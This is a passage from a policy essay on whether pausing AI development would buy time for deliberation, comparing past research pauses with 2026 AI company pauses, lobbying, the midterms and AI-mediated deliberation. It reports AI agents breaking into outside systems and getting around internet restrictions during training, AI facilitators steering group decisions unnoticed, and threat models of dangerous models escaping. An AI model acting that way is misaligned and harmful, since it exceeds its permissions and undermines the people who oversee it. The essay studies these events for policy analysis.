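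This pause came with a deliberative process from the start. HHS, the US health department, stated the "explicit goal of developing a new federal policy framework" and put an existing panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, in charge of the first stage. The board had a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits, a paper on ethics and two symposia at the National Academies to work with (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). The board finalised its advice in June 2016. The White House issued guidance to departments on 9 January 2017, and HHS adopted its framework on 19 December 2017, ending the pause (NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*).

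The process took 38 months. The advisory board's part took 20 months, and the government spent the other 18 turning its advice into policy. A new president took office during that time. Officials had imagined a time-limited process but set no end date. They could let it run on with little political damage because the people most hurt by the delay were a small number of virologists.

The framework requires a panel of officials to review certain proposals before HHS funds them. By HHS's count, the panel has reviewed four projects. Critics thought the definition was too narrow and too few proposals reached the panel, though the low number could also mean that scientists stopped proposing dangerous work. Critics also objected that the panel met in private. In 2023 the same advisory board recommended widening the framework and making reviews more transparent. In May 2025 President Trump again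 halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered officials to write another policy. The first pause ended in a decision based on far more evidence than Cambridge had, but the decision settled little for long.

### Genetically modified crops

European Union governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998, although the EU never passed a moratorium. In June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, announced that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling the products and tracing them through the food chain. Varieties already approved stayed legal.

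Lawmakers used the time to rewrite the law on releasing genetically modified organisms (2001), set up a European food safety authority (2002) and pass rules on labelling and tracing (2003). Britain also grew modified beet, maize and oilseed rape beside ordinary varieties on working farms for several seasons. The results, published in October 2003, showed less wildlife in the modified beet and spring rape fields than in the ordinary ones, and more in the modified maize. More parliamentary hearings could not have produced this evidence, because the crops had to grow. The British government ran a national debate in the summer of 2003, with hundreds of meetings, but the people who attended were more hostile to the crops than the public as a whole.

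In May 2004, after a moratorium of five years and seven months, the European Commission approved a genetically modified sweet maize. Ministers could not agree whether to accept it, so EU procedure left the decision to the Commission. The United States, Canada and Argentina had by then challenged the delays at the World Trade Organization. Several governments kept voting against new crops even after the labelling rules they had demanded were in place, so labelling had evidently not been their only objection. In 2015 the EU gave up on a common policy for cultivation and let each country ban the crops on its own territory, which more than half did.

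Switzerland has had a legal moratorium on the commercial growing of genetically modified plants for 21 years. In November 2005, 55.7% of voters supported a five-year ban. Research remained legal, and the government spent 12 million francs on a national programme to study the benefits and risks. Parliament extended the ban in 2010 so that the researchers could finish. They reported in 2012 that they had found no harm to health or the environment from the modification itself, and only small economic benefits for Swiss farms. Parliament extended the ban anyway, and has done so three more times, most recently until the end of 2030.

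Supporters of AI pauses who promise to use the time for research should take the Swiss case seriously. Switzerland funded research on genetically modified crops, got an answer and kept its ban. Keeping it wasn't necessarily irrational. Swiss farmers gain from selling food as free of genetic modification, many consumers dislike the crops, and an absence of harm is no reason to grow crops that bring little profit. Parliament has also voted on every extension. But it has repeatedly postponed a permanent law while describing the ban as temporary, and hardly anyone in Switzerland loses enough from this to force a decision.

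### AI companies in 2026

OpenAI's first training pause followed the July break-in by its own agents. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI used the time to strengthen its internal controls, and Axios reported that it would rewrite its safety rules. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published investigations of the break-in two days before the large run restarted. The investigations gave the public some independent evidence, but OpenAI decided when to resume.

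In September, after another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause. It covered all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools such as a web browser. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause therefore has no fixed end date, and the company that wants to resume also judges whether it has met the condition for doing so.

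Anthropic's pause was narrower. Its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused training for several weeks in the higher-risk environments.

As far as either company has disclosed, no public body had a say in when any of this work resumed. The companies paused to fix faults and did not claim to be making time for democratic deliberation. Two weeks is long enough for some repairs, but at the four-month doubling rate it is only about a tenth of a doubling, and it is far too little time for a legislature to use. The pauses are good evidence that a leading AI company can stop valuable training at short notice when it sees a reason to, but they provide no evidence about what a parliament would do if the company stopped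 for a year.

### Why some pauses ended in a decision

| Pause | Length | What stopped | Who deliberated | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | 7 months | The most worrying experiments | Mostly molecular biologists | They agreed on conditions for resuming |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | 7 months | P3 and P4 experiments | A board of residents, then the council | The council passed an ordinance |
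| US gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | 38 months | Federal funding for 21 studies | Expert advisers and officials | HHS adopted a review framework |
| EU modified crops, 1998–2004 | 5 years 7 months | New approvals | EU lawmakers and national governments | The Commission decided because ministers were deadlocked |
| Swiss modified crops, since 2005 | 21 years so far | Commercial growing | Voters, parliament and researchers | Five extensions, now to the end of 2030 |
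| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Some reinforcement learning | The company | The company resumed |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | No fixed length | Most work on its strongest models | The company | The company judges its own condition |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Several weeks | Higher-risk training and outside hacking tests | The company | Left to the company |

Longer pauses did not produce firmer decisions. Cambridge and the Asilomar scientists each reached a decision in seven months, while Switzerland has gone 21 years without replacing its temporary ban. Having a plan for the time helped but wasn't enough, because Switzerland carried out its plan without reaching a lasting decision.

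The Cambridge board could answer its question with evidence and a judgment about acceptable risk, and the council was willing to treat that answer as decisive. The European governments that asked for labelling rules and the Swiss legislators who waited for their research programme were also worried about questions that neither rules nor research could settle, such as what kind of farming they wanted. Frontier AI raises both kinds of question. Whether a company's safeguards can stop a model from helping to make a weapon is close to the Cambridge question, while how much work people should hand over to machines is closer to the Swiss question about farming. A pause that waited for agreement on how much work to hand over could last for decades.

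It also mattered who wanted the pause to end. In Cambridge, two powerful universities needed permission to work, and a mayor who distrusted them would gladly have refused it. Both sides had to persuade a majority of the council, and neither could get what it wanted through delay. The Swiss ban has no comparable opponent. AI is more like Cambridge in this respect, because the companies would press hard for a decision, and they would have far more money to influence it than Harvard's biologists had.

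Finally, someone must have the authority to act on the answer. The Cambridge council could pass an ordinance by majority vote, and HHS controlled its own grants. EU ministers needed a large majority to approve or reject a crop and could not reach one. An international pause on AI would need agreement among governments whose positions differ more than those of EU governments.

These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, picked because they are well documented and their outcomes are known. People remember Asilomar partly because it worked. A fair test would also include the many halts that ended quietly, and adding a few could change the pattern. The recombinant DNA cases were also easier because the evidence that arrived during and after the halt was reassuring, so nobody had to tell Harvard and MIT that they could never resume. The method may not transfer even within biology. Guttinger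 (2017), in *Trust in Science*, argues that the Asilomar ban succeeded because of a particular two-step strategy for containing the risk, which researchers can't apply to editing the genes of human embryos.

Competition was also much weaker than it is in AI, as with the technologies on Grace's list. Scientists still looked for ways around the rules. Barbara Ackermann, a Cambridge councillor, predicted that if the city banned the research, scientists would do it in their basements in nearby Belmont (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, a founder of Biogen, feared that the city's rules would delay his work, so he carried out important cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory.

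## Incidents, deadlines, lobbying and elections as causes of AI policy

Many political scientists think governments leave most subjects alone for years, until a disaster, an election or an expiring law gives them a strong reason to act. Supporters of a pause usually assume instead that governments are slow on AI because they are short of time. If the political scientists are right, a legislature with two quiet years would probably turn to other business and do most of its work on AI in the months after something went wrong.

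### Why policy moves in bursts

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials notice a problem, specialists refine proposals, sometimes for years before anyone wants them, and elections change who is in charge. Policy changes when somebody connects all three, which is possible only during what Kingdon called a policy window. Some windows open on schedule, such as when a law comes up for renewal, and others open without warning. A window closes once officials believe they have dealt with the problem, fail to agree or turn to something else.

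A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that moves an issue up the political agenda. *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland's study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines the term more narrowly. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and must affect a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at virtually the same time, so that officials can't prepare a response in private. AI incidents often don't meet this last condition, because the company whose model caused the incident may know about it first and can choose when to announce it.

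Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy on a subject stays stable for long periods, while a small group of officials and interested parties controls it, and then changes abruptly when outsiders start paying attention. One of their main examples is American nuclear power, which a friendly congressional committee oversaw for decades until critics took their case to courts, regulators and the states.

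These theories leave open whether political pressure lasts. Suppose each AI incident adds 10 units of pressure and a legislature acts at 25. If pressure never fades, the legislature acts after the third incident, however far apart the incidents are. If half of the pressure fades every three months, monthly incidents push the total past 25 on the fourth, but incidents three months apart never push it above 20. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how slowing AI could also slow lawmaking, by spacing out the incidents that make legislators act.

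Deadlines can force decisions even without a disaster. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker reported experiments in which pairs of people had a few minutes to agree on how to divide the chances of winning a prize. Pairs that ran out of time got nothing. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds. Changes to the experiments affected the terms of the agreements more than this timing.

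With extra minutes, many of those agreements would probably have come later without being any better. The EU's Digital Omnibus fits the pattern, becoming law six days before the duties it postponed were due to apply. But strangers dividing a prize already know everything they need to know, whereas legislators may have to learn how AI testing works before they can bargain sensibly, and a deadline can make them settle before they understand the question.

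### The incidents of 2026 and what followed

From July 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of cases in which their agents had accessed outside systems without authorisation, including the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In a letter to the companies' leaders, reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that Meta had reported a similar loss of control. These incidents come close to meeting Birkland's definition, mainly because they suggested that greater harm was possible.

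Much AI policy followed within five months, but some of it would have come anyway. The table groups measures by when work on them began.

| Measure | When work began | Position by late November 2026 | Binding on AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI bills | Mostly by February 2026 | Signed in September | Yes, for the companies they cover |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in June | Before Congress | Not unless it passes |
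| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Before OpenAI's July disclosure | Confirmed in September | Can lead to binding orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Before Congress | Not unless it passes |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Announced in September | Agreed by both governments | No |
| White House accord | Signed in September | In effect | No |

California's legislators must introduce most bills by February and, in an election year, pass them by the end of August. The bills that Governor Newsom signed in September followed this timetable, which predated the incidents, so the incidents did not start the process. Legislators could still amend the bills in August, however, and alarm about runaway agents may have won some votes.

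An official confirmed the FTC's investigation to Reuters on 30 September, after a summer of alarming news, which makes it look even more like a response. However, Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in. The FRONTIER Act was also a month old by then. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

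The evidence that incidents led to policy is stronger for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. In his August letter, Sanders cited the break-in, asked the companies to pause and warned that senators would act if they did not. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill the next month. But Sanders had already called in December 2025 for a national halt to new data centres, so the incidents probably gave him a stronger case for something he already wanted.

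The US–China dialogue is harder to classify. The two governments announced it after a summit between Trump and Xi that also covered trade. The incidents may explain why the agreement includes a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the summit determined the timing of the announcement. The White House accord is the most likely to be a new response, since it followed two months of disclosures and a public appeal from Amodei to slow down. But the election was five weeks away, which gave a president with low approval ratings another reason to be seen acting.

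Governments have continued to act on AI since October. Trump appointed Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported, and in Britain Burnham announced his cabinet committee on AI. On 9 November the US Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and electricity costs, including those of data centres. It is one of the year's most successful AI-related bills, but it is a response to household electricity costs and has little to do with rogue agents.

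### Who took part in the quick responses

The accord took the least public deliberation. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Congress did not vote on it, and no court can enforce it. The risk of embarrassment and the president's anger may be enough to keep companies in for now, but the next president may not care whether they leave.

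The dialogue with China similarly involves officials from two governments and sets no limit on what either country may build. In an investigation, by contrast, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents. But its investigations are mostly private, so the public learns little until the agency files a case or publishes a report.

California's bills went through committees, public testimony and recorded votes, and they bind the companies they cover. So the measures that received the most deliberation were largely those that legislators had begun before the incidents. This is partly because nobody could have drafted, debated and passed a serious statute between late July and November, even with strong political will. Bills introduced in September may still become law after proper hearings. The accord has been in force for only two months, which is too short to show whether it will last.

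The quick responses drew on ideas already available. That summer Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposed an industry agreement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can shield cooperating companies from antitrust suits. The companies would share safety practices, report incidents, pay for independent testing and follow a common procedure for slowing down. Hammond preferred this to new legislation because he thought little time was left.

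### How opponents use the time

People who oppose AI regulation keep working while a legislature deliberates. Their most persistent aim in the United States has been to override state laws, and they can try again after each defeat because they need to succeed only once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that would have Congress override them, and Build American AI, an industry-linked group, urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

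The industry also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light national rules. Its main rival, Public First, backs stricter oversight.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Amodei and others |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
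| Spent on Alex Bores' primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The fundraising figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the other figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The amounts are large for a single issue, though Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state contests.

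Leading the Future's 85% success rate overstates its influence, because the fund gave money to many candidates in safe seats. It also spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. The winners it backs may not side with its donors, either. The fund spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its donors oppose.

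Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost his congressional primary in June even though Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Other legislators may have noticed that an AI law can attract an $8 million campaign against its sponsor. But the attack also mobilised people who want stricter rules. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million.

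Little of this spending helped voters think about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future planned to advertise on subjects such as jobs and immigration, in some cases without mentioning AI. The crypto industry had used the same approach in 2024. Such a campaign can change who writes AI policy without giving citizens any arguments about that policy to consider.

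Opponents of a law also have the easier task, because a federal bill has to pass the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a veto. If a bill has a 70% chance at each stage, and the chances are independent, it has a 34% chance of becoming law. If lobbyists halve its chance at one stage, its overall chance falls to 17%, and they can choose the stage where the bill is weakest. NDTV Profit notes that access to lawmakers can be enough to block a bill or win concessions.

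Time is therefore useful to both sides of the AI debate. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, so a two-year pause that began now would extend through another election in which the industry tries to choose its regulators. Companies that had stopped their most valuable work would have even more reason to spend.

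### AI in the November midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, based on interviews with thousands of voters, reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of them but not the most crucial issue. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites NBC figures showing that 23% of voters called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major factor.

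These answers make AI look more decisive than it was, because voters could name as many major factors as they liked. In early CBS News results, roughly nine in ten voters considered government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to choose one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and AI came last at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

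The two results are compatible, because a voter can be angry about AI and still vote mainly on the price of petrol. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the issues overlapped, because voters' main worry about data centres was that they would raise electricity prices. AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

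Voters were much clearer when they could decide on data centres directly. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in the count Mills cites. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. A vote against a data centre is also weak evidence that the voter wants to slow AI. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 13% mentioned a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

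It is unclear how many votes the issue changed. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats after allowing for party and ideology, but it measured intentions, and something else could explain both attitudes. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 "AI boosters" among 15 defeated House Republicans, but that count means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. Reason, by contrast, reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because their opponents had adopted the same position.

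The Texas election changed policy before anyone voted. Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make Texas the centre of AI development, but as opposition grew he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state had to shut down the automatic system responsible. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on construction. Texas acted within months on a question that voters understood and cared about, but the speed somewhat reduced the quality of the work.

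### What the new Congress has announced

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have more AI bills than it can pass. The outgoing Republican majority declined to restrict AI, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that the Democrats' first priority should be a pause on advanced AI development, and Casar agreed. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, has a less drastic plan that would set enforceable safety standards and require companies to report incidents and undergo independent audits before release. Representative Ted Lieu wants to require companies to be able to shut their systems down.

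Hearings will probably come first. Democrats who lead House committees have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. As the majority, they will be able to back such requests with subpoenas. Public hearings could supply some of the deliberation that Schumer's private forums did not, and they don't require the president's signature or 60 Senate votes.

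Federal legislation needs the support of both Congress and the president, unless Congress can override a veto. Trump opposes binding safety rules, and Democrats disagree among themselves about whether to license AI companies, charter them like banks or make them liable for damage. The National Law Review predicts that attention will shift quickly to the 2028 presidential race and says that comprehensive legislation may be out of reach without a major AI incident. It also says Congress is now much less likely to override state laws, because most Democrats want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed.

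The extra time between 2023 and the summer of 2026 did not lead to a federal law on frontier AI, and a series of serious incidents had not led to one by the end of November. The incidents did lead to promises, bills and a president willing to sign legislation. The election may matter more because it gave control of committees to people who want to legislate, though voters were thinking mainly about the economy and the state of democracy.

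### Preparing before a window opens

Supporters of more time can accept nearly all of this. They can reply that even if it takes a crisis to make a legislature act, it will act well only if somebody has already written a good bill and trained people to carry it out. Kingdon's specialists do that work in the years when nobody is paying attention, so the time before a crisis can matter a great deal even if it produces no law by itself.

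Congress argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills without passing a comprehensive law. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and by August 1990 Congress had passed the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against it. The spill broke the deadlock, but legislators already knew the issues and had draft provisions to use. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more discussion of how to prevent damage than hurricanes did. Scientists and engineers who study earthquakes had formed an organised community that could press for better policy after each one, while hurricanes had no comparable group.

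Some of this preparation exists for AI. The FRONTIER Act was ready before the incidents and now has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, will enter the House in January with experience passing such laws. METR and Redwood Research had investigators who could examine OpenAI's break-in within weeks.

The White House accord calls for outside auditors, but few organisations can audit a frontier laboratory, and auditors can't get enough practice in the fortnight after a disaster. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the July letter on pacing, wanted to use slower AI development to build up independent auditors and give them plenty of practice.

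Preparation depends more on people and money than on AI companies stopping. Legislative staff drafted the FRONTIER Act, and states passed their laws, while AI was advancing at full speed. And if a pause led to fewer incidents, legislators who had used the time to prepare a bill would need another reason to vote on it, such as an election or the end of the pause.

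## When a pause should begin and what should end it

Supporters of a pause have to choose when it should start and what should end it, and both choices affect how much deliberation it would produce. If governments start too early, citizens have little evidence to discuss, but if they wait too long, they may no longer be able to stop AI development. A pause that is due to end also gives legislators a deadline, which many seem to need before they act.

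### The case for waiting

In 2023 a group of people who all considered AI dangerous held an online debate about pausing it. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls one of the main positions the "surgical pause". Its supporters would wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, so that alignment researchers could study the most capable models. They would also save their country's lead over its rivals until it was most useful. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for almost two years and still be first. *Pause For Thought* accepts that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how large the lead is.

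A similar argument applies to public deliberation, if better AI could make it faster. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes how American patients, doctors and experts redesigned the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years. If AI could fit three years of deliberation into one, a country that could pause for only one year would gain a lot by delaying the pause until the tools were ready.

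### What AI can do for deliberation

The best-known evidence that AI can help people deliberate comes from Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In groups of about five, each person privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading drafts. Participants rank these, criticise the winner in private, and rank revised versions. The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

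To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups a mediator and offered them a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals.

The researchers also measured agreement within groups by subtracting the percentage of members on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. A 3–2 split scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points after AI mediation. It did not change among people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation itself seems to have mattered. The revised statements also gave minority opinions more than proportional weight, about 36%, when minorities made up 29% of the groups on average.

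In the spring of 2023 the team ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. They met for an hour a week over three weeks, and agreement rose again. The share who wanted fewer people in prison went from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not move. But this assembly left out expert testimony, which took up much of the first two days at EPFL. The Habermas Machine also can't check facts, so if everyone in a group is wrong about something, it may well repeat the mistake.

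These results are a weaker reason to delay a pause than they first appear. The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a small and dated model, yet it outperformed a version that prompted the much newer Gemini 1.5 Pro. Training the mediator on people's responses apparently mattered more than using a more capable model. Developers could do that training during a pause, though Tessler and colleagues expect that combining it with a larger model would improve the results further.

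Later experiments have had mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, so the group could find the right answer only by sharing them. Without help, 32.6% of groups agreed on the right candidate. With a facilitator based on GPT-5, 56.5% did, a large improvement, though more than two-fifths still failed. The facilitator was not given the answer. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early favourites. Unlike this task, many questions about AI have no correct answer, such as how much risk a country should accept.

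Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied a question of that kind in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. They gave groups of three five minutes to discuss how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement among the 879 participants, but participants preferred having one. The results may differ from the Habermas Machine's because these facilitators were general-purpose models with written instructions and had a third of the time.

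AI also speeds up only part of the process. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives that deliberate for people, points out that AI mediators save the mediator's time but not the participants'. People still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Legislation has the same limit. The EU AI Act took 39 months, of which lawyers, translators and final votes took almost eight. Even if AI had eliminated those eight months, the Act would still have taken about 31.

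### The case for starting early

Governments have to negotiate an international pause and agree on inspections before it can start, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Suppose they want to stop when the best models can do tasks that would take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. At the four-month doubling rate, talks that take 12 months have to begin when models can manage 250-hour tasks, and talks that take 24 months have to begin when models can manage tasks of about 31 hours.

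National halts can be much quicker. In 2026 American export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline, and OpenAI stopped training its strongest models within days of an incident. But these halts needed no foreign inspectors, and they are weak evidence of how quickly the United States and China could agree to a halt.

People who want to pause later often assume that a country can pause only once. Supporters of an early pause reply that the first one builds the institutions and experience for the next, and shows the public that stopping is possible. Some past cases support them. OpenAI paused more widely in September 2026 than it had in August, Cambridge recalled its review board when companies wanted to manufacture with recombinant DNA, and the US government halted gain-of-function funding again in 2025. However, a pause that seemed pointless could make people less willing to try another.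 A halt in 2023 would have frozen AI at a time horizon of about four minutes, and many voters might have concluded that the danger was imaginary.

Relying on AI for deliberation has its own risks. Parisi and colleagues found that their AI facilitators shifted the share of money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, even where overall agreement stayed the same. This analysis was exploratory, so the exact figure needs replication. Participants said they liked the facilitators mainly because the discussion felt inclusive, but the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators influenced the outcome. A citizens' assembly on AI might therefore not notice its facilitator steering it.

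The risk is greater when the assembly's subject is the AI industry. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and a pause would restrict Google. There is no evidence that the researchers biased it, and they found no political slant when they looked for it. But the assembly's members would have good reason to ask for a mediator that no AI company controls. The mediator's predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would give them less influence over the statement.

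*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a machine built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation, since Habermas did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a good group statement can record a disagreement that people regard as fairly settled. Even so, an assembly that got used to leaving its hard disagreements to software would give up the work that makes its judgment valuable.

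The prospect of better AI is therefore a poor reason to delay a pause meant for deliberation. The tools for deliberation already exist, people's attention is scarcer, and more persuasive models could make the process less trustworthy. Waiting for evidence about the dangers is a stronger reason, but it has to be weighed against the chance that governments wait until they can no longer act.

### How governments could lose the ability to pause

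Barnett (2026) examines that chance in *The Closing Window*, published in August. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting AI development. He assumes that governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing, move AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the ban, and inspect one another. He identifies 15 ways such a system could become difficult or impossible, and judges how reversible each would be.

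His main concern is "catastrophically dangerous" models, meaning those that could cause a catastrophe themselves, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. A leading open model takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, it can't prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy.

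The table applies Barnett's ratings to a pause that stops large training runs and does nothing else. It combines some of his 15 causes.

| How governments could lose control | Can they reverse it? (Barnett) | During a pause on large training runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to places nobody tracks | With difficulty | Continues |
| More countries and companies learn to make advanced chips | With difficulty | Continues |
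| Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Yes | Continues |
| Developers learn to train across many small sites | With difficulty | Continues |
| Better methods reduce the computing needed | Almost impossible | Slows at most |
| Limits on research fail | With difficulty | Does not arise, because there are none |
| A company trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Stops while the computing limit is low enough |
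| Such a model, or one that runs autonomously, escapes or goes public | Almost impossible | Stops, unless one already exists |
| Society comes to depend on AI, or to support its development | With difficulty | Continues with existing models |
| AI companies gain political influence | Yes | Continues |
| States refuse inspections, or nobody enforces the rules | Yes | Depends on diplomacy |
| Power spreads among more states, or the US and China go to war | With difficulty | Continues |

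A training pause stops few of these causes, but those few include some of the worst, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has spread. The main gap is research, which keeps reducing the computing needed for a given level of capability. Estimates of that reduction range from 3 to 60 times a year. After two years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ at the slowest rate and fewer than 3 × 10²² at the fastest. Dangerous training could then fall below the limit and resume legally.

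Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Few legislatures could complete a serious law on frontier AI in that time. California's SB 53 took nine months even with an earlier bill to build on, and the EU's far broader Act took 39 months to enter into force. A pause long enough for lawmaking would therefore have to restrict research as well as training.

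Barnett gives no date for when the window closes, and his ratings are one researcher's judgments. He argues that governments should act early because nobody can measure how close they are to a point of no return. That reasoning could justify almost any precaution at almost any time, but the measures he recommends are fairly modest, and none of them stops AI development. He wants governments to find out where AI chips are, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor chips, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and start talks with China.

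Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose similar machinery, which they call a "Compute Pause Button". It includes a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers, and hardware that blocks computing beyond a set amount. They admit that some of these mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready for use. A country unsure when to pause can start work on them now. If governments do this work, they keep the option to pause while giving up far less than an immediate halt would require, and the question of whether to pause early or late becomes less urgent.

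### Fixed terms and conditions

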